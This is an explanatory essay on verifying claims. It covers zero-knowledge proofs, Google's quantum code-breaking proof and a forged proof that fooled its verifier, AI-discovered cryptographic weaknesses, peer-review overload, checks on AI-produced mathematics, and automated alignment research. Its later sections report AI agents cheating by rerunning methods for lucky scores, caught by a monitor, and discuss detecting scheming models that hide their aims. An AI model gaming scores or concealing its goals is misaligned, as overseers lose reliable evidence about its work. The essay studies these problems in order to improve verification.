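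A *zero-knowledge proof* certifies that a program ran correctly and produced a given output, without requiring readers to trust the maker of the processor. It reveals nothing about the program's private inputs beyond what the output shows. Trail of Bits' *We beat Google's zero-knowledge proof of quantum cryptanalysis* (2026) gives the example of a program that adds two secret numbers and publishes the total, 5. Anyone can verify that the program ran and got 5, but can't tell whether the numbers were 2 and 3 or 1 and 4.

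OtterSec's *Unfaithful claims* puts this more formally. The proof is meant to convince a verifier that there is some T for which

VM(P, X, T) → Y

Here VM is a simulated computer, P is a public program, X is its public input and Y is its output. T is the private record of the run, including the secret numbers in the example. The verifier checks algebraic equations that hold if each step follows correctly from the one before, so it doesn't have to repeat the run.

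For an AI evaluation, P would run the model on the test questions and grade its answers. The weights and questions would stay private, X would contain their hashes, and Y would be the score. The proof would establish that this program produced this score from these files. Like hardware attestation, it would not show that the questions were good, that the grader marked the answers correctly, or that the developer had published every attempt.

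The main obstacle is that creating a proof takes a great deal of extra computing, because the company has to prove every step of the run. The finished proof can still be only a few hundred bytes long. In April 2026 Bicakci considered the computing requirement prohibitive for models with tens of billions of parameters, and regarded such proofs as an option for the medium to long term. In the meantime, people have used zero-knowledge proofs for much smaller computations.

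### Google's secret circuits

One of these concerned code-breaking. Elliptic curve cryptography protects Bitcoin and many other systems, and a large enough quantum computer could break it. In March 2026, *Safeguarding cryptocurrency by disclosing quantum vulnerabilities responsibly* (Babbush and Neven, 2026) announced that Google had found a way to do this with fewer than 500,000 physical qubits (the quantum counterpart of bits), about a twentieth of the earlier requirement. To avoid helping attackers, Google published a zero-knowledge proof instead of its *circuits*, the sequences of quantum operations.

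*Securing Elliptic Curve Cryptocurrencies against Quantum Vulnerabilities* (Babbush et al., 2026) states exactly what the proof covers. For one of the two circuits, the proof shows that Google has a circuit with a particular hash, that it uses at most 1,175 error-corrected qubits and 2.7 million Toffoli gates (the most resource-intensive operations), and that it correctly adds points on Bitcoin's elliptic curve for 9,024 test inputs. This addition is one step of the attack, which repeats it 28 times. The figure of 500,000 physical qubits also depends on assumptions about future hardware, which the proof does not cover.

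Google used the Fiat–Shamir technique to derive the test inputs from a hash of the circuit. A circuit that failed on 1% of all inputs would have practically no chance of passing. One that failed on 0.1% would pass about once in 8,000 tries, and a cheater could keep making trivial changes to the circuit to get new test inputs. But the attack can tolerate such rare failures.

The program behind the proof was a bigger problem. Two weeks later, Trail of Bits published its own proof, which described a circuit with 1,164 qubits and no Toffoli gates. Google's verifier accepted it, and nothing in the proof distinguished it from a real breakthrough, but the circuit actually used nearly six million Toffoli gates. Google's program simulated the circuit and counted its operations, but it did not check that each operation's code number was valid, presumably because the extra checks would have made the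 proof take more computation. With certain invalid codes, the program performed the operation without counting it. A second bug let the circuit erase a qubit in a way that a real quantum circuit can't.

The forged proof correctly showed that Google's program had run and reported zero Toffoli gates, but the program was wrong about the circuit. Google fixed the bugs, and they did not affect its own scientific claims. The proof software can also fail. OtterSec examined six systems for proving that programs ran correctly and found ways to make all of them accept false results.

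Better evidence for Google's claim came about two months after the announcement, when Schrottenloher (2026) described circuits with similar costs in *Optimized Point Addition Circuits for Elliptic Curve Discrete Logarithms* and released them for anyone to test. One of the circuits needs 1,192 qubits and about 2.4 million Toffoli gates. According to PostQuantum's *Google’s Secret Quantum Circuits for Breaking ECC Reproduced and Improved* (2026), Craig Gidney, who designed Google's circuits, congratulated him and concluded that researchers should publish such work openly. The secrecy had drawn attention to the problem, and everyone knew from the announcement that a solution existed. The main technique was already in one of the Google team's earlier papers.

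Secrecy also made the circuits harder to build on. *Efficient Record-and-Replay Arithmetic for Quantum Elliptic-Curve Point Addition* (2026) lists the evidence that each published design works and labels Google's "ZK-attested". Its comparison with Google's design uses the upper limits in the proof because the actual resource requirements are still unknown.

### The cryptography announcement of December 2026

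On 5 December 2026, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI jointly announced that, while testing unreleased models, researchers at each company had found weaknesses in the mathematics underlying some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies said that the weaknesses were not an immediate threat to the public. They do not affect the US government's post-quantum standards, which are meant to withstand quantum computers. The companies told the government before making the announcement. They did not name the algorithms, and they are withholding their methods and the exact dates of the discoveries.

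Two days earlier, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) had vouched for a discovery after a warning from the US National Security Agency (NSA). *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research* (Martin, 2026) reports that the NCSC's chief technology officer, Ollie Whitehouse, called the discovery "new" and "valid" and said it concerned algorithms in current use. He would not say which algorithms, or whether the threat involved quantum computers. The NCSC had learned of the discovery from its US partner through classified channels, and Whitehouse referred questions to the NSA about who had made it.

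Two companies and the agencies of two governments therefore support the claim, but they are not four independent witnesses, because the companies told the US government, which told the NCSC. British support adds much more if British cryptographers tested the attack themselves than if they relied on an American summary. Whitehouse's reported remarks don't show which they did, and the joint statement doesn't show whether the companies found the same weaknesses. If the companies did, each discovery would be good evidence for the other.

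The organisations' actions are more informative. Anthropic and OpenAI had planned to move their own systems to post-quantum cryptography several years from now, but brought the move forward to the first half of 2027. The NSA urged operators of the most sensitive US networks to speed up too. The Information's *OpenAI Tells Researchers to Steer Clear of Cryptography-Breaking Math* reports that OpenAI's research chief, Mark Chen, told staff to stop using its AI on problems that might break cryptography. These steps would be a lot of trouble to take to support a bluff. The parties do have other motives, since the companies benefit from looking capable and the NCSC already wanted organisations to take its migration deadlines more seriously. But experts in government have seen evidence that the public hasn't, so the weaknesses are very likely real.

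Judging how serious a cryptographic attack is can be much harder than confirming that it is new and valid. Knodel (2026), in *How to Respond Not if but When Encryption Algorithms Are Put to the Test*, points out that a mathematical breakthrough doesn't necessarily break a cryptographic system. Suppose the best known attack on a cipher takes 2¹²⁸ steps and someone finds one that takes 2¹⁰⁰. The new attack is about 270 million times faster, and anyone could truthfully call it new and valid. But a machine performing a billion billion steps per second would need 40,000 years to finish it.

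Anthropic had been far more open in July. *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes an attack on HAWK, a proposed post-quantum signature scheme, and another on a weakened form of the widely used cipher AES. Neither affected systems in use, so Anthropic could publish both at little risk. In *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (Cryptography Engineering, 2026), the cryptographer Matthew Green explains that the HAWK attack is very easy to verify. It takes a few hours on a weaker version of the scheme, so anyone can run the code and see whether it recovers the secret key. The AES result is a subtler speed-up. A Lean proof could help to confirm it, but experts would still have to check that the theorem being proved is the right one.

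Outside experts could also examine a secret method in confidence. As rumours spread in late November, cryptographers formed the Cryptography Incident Review Group to assess advances in code-breaking. Otto (2026) reported in *Cryptographers form review group in the midst of rumors over encryption discoveries* that no public evidence confirmed a practical break at the time. CircleID's *Cryptographers Form Group to Advise on Disclosure of Cryptographic Breaks* reports that the group has 21 members. If the companies showed the group their methods, and it chose reviewers who work for neither the companies nor the agencies that vouched for the discovery, the public would have those reviewers' word.

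### Solving a public challenge

Someone who can break a code can demonstrate it without explaining how. If a stranger publishes a number far too large for any known method to factor, and a company returns the factors the next day, the company has a better method. Anyone can check the answer by multiplying the factors together, but the factors reveal almost nothing about how the method works.

The company must not be able to get the factors any other way. If it chose the number itself, it could have produced it by multiplying two primes. Even if someone else chooses the number, that person may know the factors and could leak them.

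Elliptic curve cryptography allows a challenge to which nobody knows the answer in advance. A private key is a whole number k, and the matching public key is kG, the result of adding a fixed point G to itself k times. Calculating kG from k is easy, but finding k from kG should be practically impossible. The organisers could wait for the next day's newspaper headlines and use a hash of them to choose a random point Q on the curve. Some k satisfies kG = Q, but nobody knows what it is. If the company returned k before a deadline, anyone could calculate kG and compare it with Q. (This is only an illustration, since the companies have not said whether their discoveries concern elliptic curves.)

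A challenge is less useful for an attack that is faster than earlier ones but still far too slow to finish. The organisers could set a smaller version of the problem, with a deadline that known methods couldn't meet. CryptanalysisBench, a set of 191 code-breaking tasks for AI models, includes scaled-down versions of ciphers and other schemes. According to the abstract in Schneier on Security's *Measuring LLMs’ Ability to Perform Cryptanalysis* (2026), practical attacks can be verified automatically. But success on a small version may show only that the company has a lot of computers, and the attack may not work as well at full size.

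A public challenge would also reveal which algorithm is weak, and Anthropic and OpenAI chose not to disclose that. As Google found, merely knowing that a solution exists can help others find it. The companies could instead let the NCSC or the review group set a challenge in private. The examiners could then check the companies' ability independently of the companies, and attest to everyone else that they had passed.

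## Using both kinds of check together

Many pipelines run a machine check first and give people only what passes, because a machine check can usually run on every piece of work and careful human reading can't. Suppose a research group has 1,000 results, of which 300 are wrong. The machine check stops 90% of the wrong ones and passes 95% of the right ones. Reviewers then read the 695 that pass. For simplicity, assume they never reject a right result.

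| Stage | Right | Wrong | Share right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Submitted | 700 | 300 | 70% |
| After the machine check | 665 | 30 | 95.7% |
| After reviewers who catch 70% of the errors | 665 | 9 | 98.7% |
| After reviewers who catch 20% of the errors | 665 | 24 | 96.5% |

If the automated check misses 10% of wrong results and reviewers miss 30%, the two together should miss 3%, or 9 of the 300 wrong results. But multiplying the rates is valid only if reviewers find the mistakes the automated check missed as easily as any others, and those mistakes may well be harder to find. If reviewers catch only 20% of them, the human stage adds little, and 24 wrong results remain.

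The reviewers' record of catching 70% of errors may still be accurate. If they read all 1,000 results, they might catch 210 of the 300 mistakes, but the machine might have stopped 204 of those anyway, leaving 6 that only the reviewers would catch. Their record on unscreened work is then a poor guide to how they will do on screened work. After screening, they would read 695 results. That is about 33 for each mistake caught if they catch 70% of the remaining mistakes, but 116 if they catch only those 6.

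Human review therefore adds most when reviewers look for mistakes the machine can't detect. A referee who rechecks the inferences in a Lean proof will find almost nothing, because the kernel has already checked them. Comparing the formal statement with the author's claim is more useful, since it may reveal a mismatch that no kernel could detect. The group could measure how much reviewers add by planting errors that pass the machine check and counting how many the reviewers find.

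Someone also has to decide what to do with the 305 results that the machine rejected, of which only 35, about one in nine, are right. With the conservative number checker for research papers, by contrast, most of the uncertified numbers were traceable, so people have to look at them.

### When claims outrun the checkers

Human reading is the scarce part of such a pipeline. You, Cao and Gurevych (2026), in *Preventing the Collapse of Peer Review Requires Verification-First AI*, model what happens when a journal or conference doesn't have enough of it. They use these quantities:

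- R is the number of claims that arrive in a given period.
- C is the effective cost of checking one claim. It equals the actual cost divided by how decisive the evidence is, on a scale from 0 to 1, so a ten-hour check that only half settles the matter counts as twenty hours.
- B is the checking capacity in the same period.
- Λ = RC/B is the *verification pressure*.
- q is the share of claims that get a real check. It is 1 if Λ is at most 1, and 1/Λ otherwise.
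- r compares the errors in superficial judgements with the real differences in quality between papers. It is the ratio of their variances.

Papers that don't get a real check get a superficial judgement, based on signs such as benchmark scores or technical-looking prose. The correlation between a paper's score and its true quality is then

ρ = 1/√(1 + (1 − q)²r)

Suppose a conference receives 1,000 papers that take ten hours each to check, and its reviewers have 5,000 hours. Then Λ is 2 and q is 0.5. With r = 5, the correlation is 0.67. If submissions double, the correlation falls to 0.51. If reviewers could check everything, it would be 1, no matter how unreliable their superficial judgements were.

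You et al. say that each paper gets either a real check or a superficial one, but their formula gives every paper a blend of the two. If each paper gets one or the other, the term (1 − q) should not be squared, and the correlations in the example are 0.53 and 0.46. The direction of their conclusion stays the same, but overload does more damage than they calculate.

They also model how authors respond. An author puts a share e of their effort into sound work and the rest into making the paper look good, and chooses e to maximise

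f(e) + (1 − q)γ(1 − e)

Here f is the return on sound work, which diminishes as e grows, and γ measures how much polish raises a score when nobody checks. With f(e) = 2e − e² and γ = 2.5, for example, an author puts all their effort into sound work if reviewers check every paper, 37.5% if they check half, and none if they check a fifth. In general, authors stop doing sound work once (1 − q)γ is at least as large as the return on the first bit of effort they put into it. This threshold doesn't depend on r, so a conference's decisions may still look reliable after its authors have lost the incentive to do sound work.

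You et al. call this collapse a mathematical inevitability if AI keeps making papers easier to produce and polish while checking capacity stays fixed. The result depends on γ continuing to grow. In the illustration, if γ stayed below 2, authors would do some sound work even without any checking.

A machine check reduces what reviewers have to read. If it removes 305 of the 1,000 papers, the pressure in the example falls from 2 to about 1.4, though it would rise to 2.8 if submissions doubled. You and colleagues want AI tools to produce evidence that people can inspect instead of imitating human reviews. For example, a tool could rerun an experiment with different random seeds. They also propose auditing a random sample of accepted papers, so that publishing a fragile result carries a risk for its author.

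They warn that checks can become a formality. At NeurIPS 2024, an AI assistant helped authors comply with a checklist, but authors could satisfy it with made-up justifications. A test that runs the code and keeps the log is harder to pass with words alone than a form that requires a written paragraph. Heavy computing requirements would also disadvantage poorer research groups.

The model is deliberately simple. It reduces a paper's quality to one number and assumes papers get real checks at random, whereas committees choose where to direct their attention. It also leaves out other purposes of peer review, such as giving feedback. You et al. explain how to estimate the quantities at real conferences, but their own numbers are illustrative. They accept that the theory would be wrong or incomplete if some field's decisions still tracked quality closely despite heavy overload and noisy judgements.

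### Checking OpenAI's May 2026 proof

The unit distance problem is to find how many pairs among n points in the plane can be exactly one unit apart. Paul Erdős conjectured that this maximum grows barely faster than n. In May 2026 an internal OpenAI model disproved this by constructing sets of n points with at least n¹⁺ᵟ such pairs, for some fixed δ greater than zero.

The proof went through an AI grader, then OpenAI's staff, then outside mathematicians. OpenAI's announcement (2026) describes the outside check but doesn't mention the grader, so readers can't tell how many wrong proofs the grader stopped or how many it passed on to the staff. Such a filter is useful because the model had worked on a collection of Erdős's problems. Understanding AI's *OpenAI’s math breakthrough played to AI’s strengths* reports that the model solved this problem only about half the time, even with the largest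 computing budget OpenAI tested.

Two members of staff, Mark Sellke and Mehtaab Sawhney, asked the number theorist Daniel Litt to check the proof because he knew the techniques it used. In *Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture* (Alon, Bloom and colleagues, 2026), Litt writes that it didn't take him long to become convinced. That paper has nine authors, though Kallel and El Louadi name only the first five in *Verification abundance, adjudication scarcity*. Not all nine were independent referees. Timothy Gowers, for example, writes that he lacks the background in algebraic number theory to assess the proof in detail, and comments instead on what the result means for AI.

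The nine mathematicians approved the proof and also wrote a shorter version that anyone with the right training can read and check. The original argument had to control many prime numbers at once, and Will Sawin saw that one was enough. According to the blog Computational Complexity (2026), the joint paper gives a δ of about 6 × 10⁻³⁸, and Sawin then raised it to 0.014 in his own paper.

Victor Wang, another of the nine, thinks the checking went smoothly because the argument fits in a few pages. People might have been less willing to spend time on the details of a longer proof. Melanie Matchett Wood adds that a success like this doesn't show how often AI systems have wrongly claimed to have a proof. She expects it will often be easier for AI to convince people it has a proof than to find a correct one, and thinks mathematicians are not ready for this.

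Outside experts checked the mathematics but not how the model found it. Scientific American's *OpenAI announces AI’s biggest math breakthrough yet* reports that no outside expert saw the model's original output, only an edited version of its reasoning. People had also used OpenAI's Codex to polish the proof the experts read. Outsiders therefore have only OpenAI's word that the model produced the mathematics in one go, though this doesn't affect the theorem, which can be checked from the written proof.

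OpenAI's August release of ten Lean-checked results had much stronger machine checking and weaker human review. The project's records list the results as "agent-reviewed", which Kallel and El Louadi take to mean that no human expert had checked whether the formal statements matched the original questions. A dispute followed over a claimed counterexample to Connes's rigidity conjecture. A critic argued that the counterexample used groups that fail a condition in the conjecture, and some people tried to settle the dispute by asking language models which side was right.

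Part of that argument looks unnecessary. Kallel and El Louadi themselves say that the Lean statement includes the disputed condition and defines it in the standard way. If so, Lean's acceptance of the proof already establishes that the groups satisfy it. Experts would do better to check the definitions of the other concepts, which OpenAI's system wrote itself. The statement is only 223 lines long, but judging it requires knowing both Lean and von Neumann algebras, and very few people do. OpenAI can produce another result for less than $2,000 in computing, so experts' time will limit how many results anyone can properly assess.

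### Looking for counterexamples first

Economic theorists can rarely use Lean, because few of their concepts have formal versions yet. In *Theorist Toolbox*, Koren (2026) tries to build a substitute from several weaker checks. In his main method, Claude Opus 4.8 proposes a result and a second model, OpenAI's GPT-5.5, tries to refute it. Koren examines each objection himself, and simulations test the formulas on random data. He proceeds only with claims that survive the search for counterexamples.

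Anyone can check a counterexample. Claude claimed that a scheme for university grades left incentives unchanged in every case. GPT-5.5 found a case with two students and two courses where this failed, so the claim became a weaker one about the average. GPT-5.5 also proved that another scheme could not balance its budget, as Claude had claimed, and showed that a complicated correction in a third claim was unnecessary.

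Searching for a counterexample first can save the effort of trying to prove something false, which matters because language models often produce convincing proofs of false theorems. But a failed search does not prove a claim, since there may be a counterexample that neither the model nor the simulations tried, so the surviving claims still need proofs. GPT-5.5 also raises many false alarms, such as treating a standard convention as an error, so Koren's rule is to check the algebra before accepting or rejecting an objection.

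A larger version of the method splits a project among several agents and requires a reviewer agent to approve each part. The reviewer rejected a scheme for rewarding honest grading. The scheme scored each grader using a number unrelated to what that grader had observed, so a grader who always reported the same value would do better than an honest one.

Koren compares these methods with a single careful pass by Claude alone, which produced the most polished text and had the least checking. He concludes that outside verification matters more than the capability of the model, but the experiment can't show this, because Claude Opus 4.8 did the main work in all three runs. The experiment covered one problem, and he labels all the mathematics in the paper as unverified. He also takes some confidence from two runs that reached the same unusual formula, but they could share a mistake because the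 same model produced both.

### Safety research with a score

Researchers who want AI models to behave well can divide the work similarly if they can measure the behaviour. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, had AI agents try to reduce ten kinds of bad behaviour in small open models. These included deception, giving in to a user's mistaken beliefs, and following harmful instructions hidden in a document. The agents, which ran on Claude Opus 4.8, read the literature, proposed training methods and tested them. For all ten behaviours, the leading method also improved the model's results on a benchmark the agents had not seen.

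Chen and colleagues chose failures for which others had already built benchmarks. For each failure, the agents tried to improve three to five benchmarks at once. On each benchmark, a method is scored by what fraction it closes of the gap between the untrained model's result and a perfect one. If a model starts at 40% and training raises it to 70%, the method has closed half the gap. The overall score is the geometric mean of these scores, so a method that closes the whole gap on one benchmark and none of it on another scores zero. In a separate test, agents that worked on a single benchmark found methods that didn't carry over to new situations.

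Other parts of the design protect the score. The agents submit a trained model to a separate evaluator and never see the test questions. They must describe their method before training, and they can't change the description once they see the result. Another copy of Claude compares the description with the code and rejects methods that use test data or copy a stronger model. A trial takes about half an hour on one processor, so the agents could make many attempts.

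Twenty-eight experienced researchers had proposed 30 methods for seven of the ten failures, and the agents' best method outperformed theirs on all seven. For deception, Anthropic reports that the agents closed 85% of the gap, compared with 20% for the human ideas. Chen and colleagues don't treat this as a direct comparison because the researchers could not revise their ideas after seeing results, while the agents' figure is the best of roughly 150 attempts.

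The check on side effects was weak. A method failed only if the model became clearly worse at general knowledge, arithmetic or following instructions, and with 200 to 300 questions per test, the check could miss a drop of less than about 11 points. The winning methods made the models worse at following instructions in all ten cases, by 9.5 to 12 points in five of them. Each drop was within the margin of error, but ten drops out of ten are unlikely to be due to chance. A larger test would probably have rejected some of these methods.

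Even here, much of the checking is attestation. People read about 25 examples from each benchmark before accepting it, and language models grade some of the answers. In the final test, one copy of Claude Sonnet 4.6 tries to provoke bad behaviour and another judges the result. A monitor that also ran on Claude flagged 39 of the 1,601 methods (2.4%) as cheating. Most of these cases involved rerunning the same method to get a higher score by chance. The true rate could be higher, since nobody knows how many cases the monitor missed.

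### Safety research without one

Many of the most important questions in AI safety have no benchmark or answer key, such as how people can supervise AI systems that understand more than they do, or how to find out what a model knows but doesn't reveal. People may also not recognise a good answer to these questions. Chen and colleagues cite an argument by Bowkis and others that automating this work could be dangerous, because people's flawed judgement would let through mistakes made by an AI researching them. Using a model as the judge doesn't solve this, since the best model in TASTE agreed with experts about research proposals only 60% of the time.

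One reply is that researchers can recast parts of these questions so that answers can be scored. Wen, Qiu and colleagues did this for supervision in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*. A weak model supervises the training of a stronger one, standing in for a person supervising a more capable AI system. The researchers have the correct answers but leave them out of the training, so they can measure how well the strong model learned from the weak model's imperfect supervision.

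The score is the *performance gap recovered*. Suppose the weak model gets 60% of questions right, and the strong model would get 80% if it trained on the correct answers. A method that brings the strong model to 70% without those answers has recovered half the gap, a score of 0.5. Anthropic reports that its agents reached 0.97 on a set of chat data, after 800 hours of combined work that cost about $18,000.

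Such a score shows that a method works on the stand-in problem. Someone still has to judge whether a weak model's mistakes resemble those a person would make when supervising a far more capable system. This is much like judging whether a Lean theorem matches the author's claim, and a fidelity audit like the one Eigner and colleagues propose could at least list the differences between the stand-in and the original problem. If the stand-in is poor, a better score may not help solve the original problem.

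The essay *Can we safely automate alignment research* suggests using automated researchers to improve evaluation methods, including ways to detect *scheming*, where an AI system hides its real aims. For instance, researchers could train a model to conceal a known flaw and count how often a method finds it. They would know the right answer in advance, as they do when they plant errors to test human reviewers. The result may not hold for a model that learned to hide something on its own.

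Recasting also requires knowing what to look for. Chen and colleagues point out that some failures may be too new or too rare for anyone to have built a benchmark for them. Others may appear only after an agent has worked for days, so a trial would take days instead of half an hour. They worry that AI systems would then improve faster in capability than in safety, because feedback on capability is easier to get.
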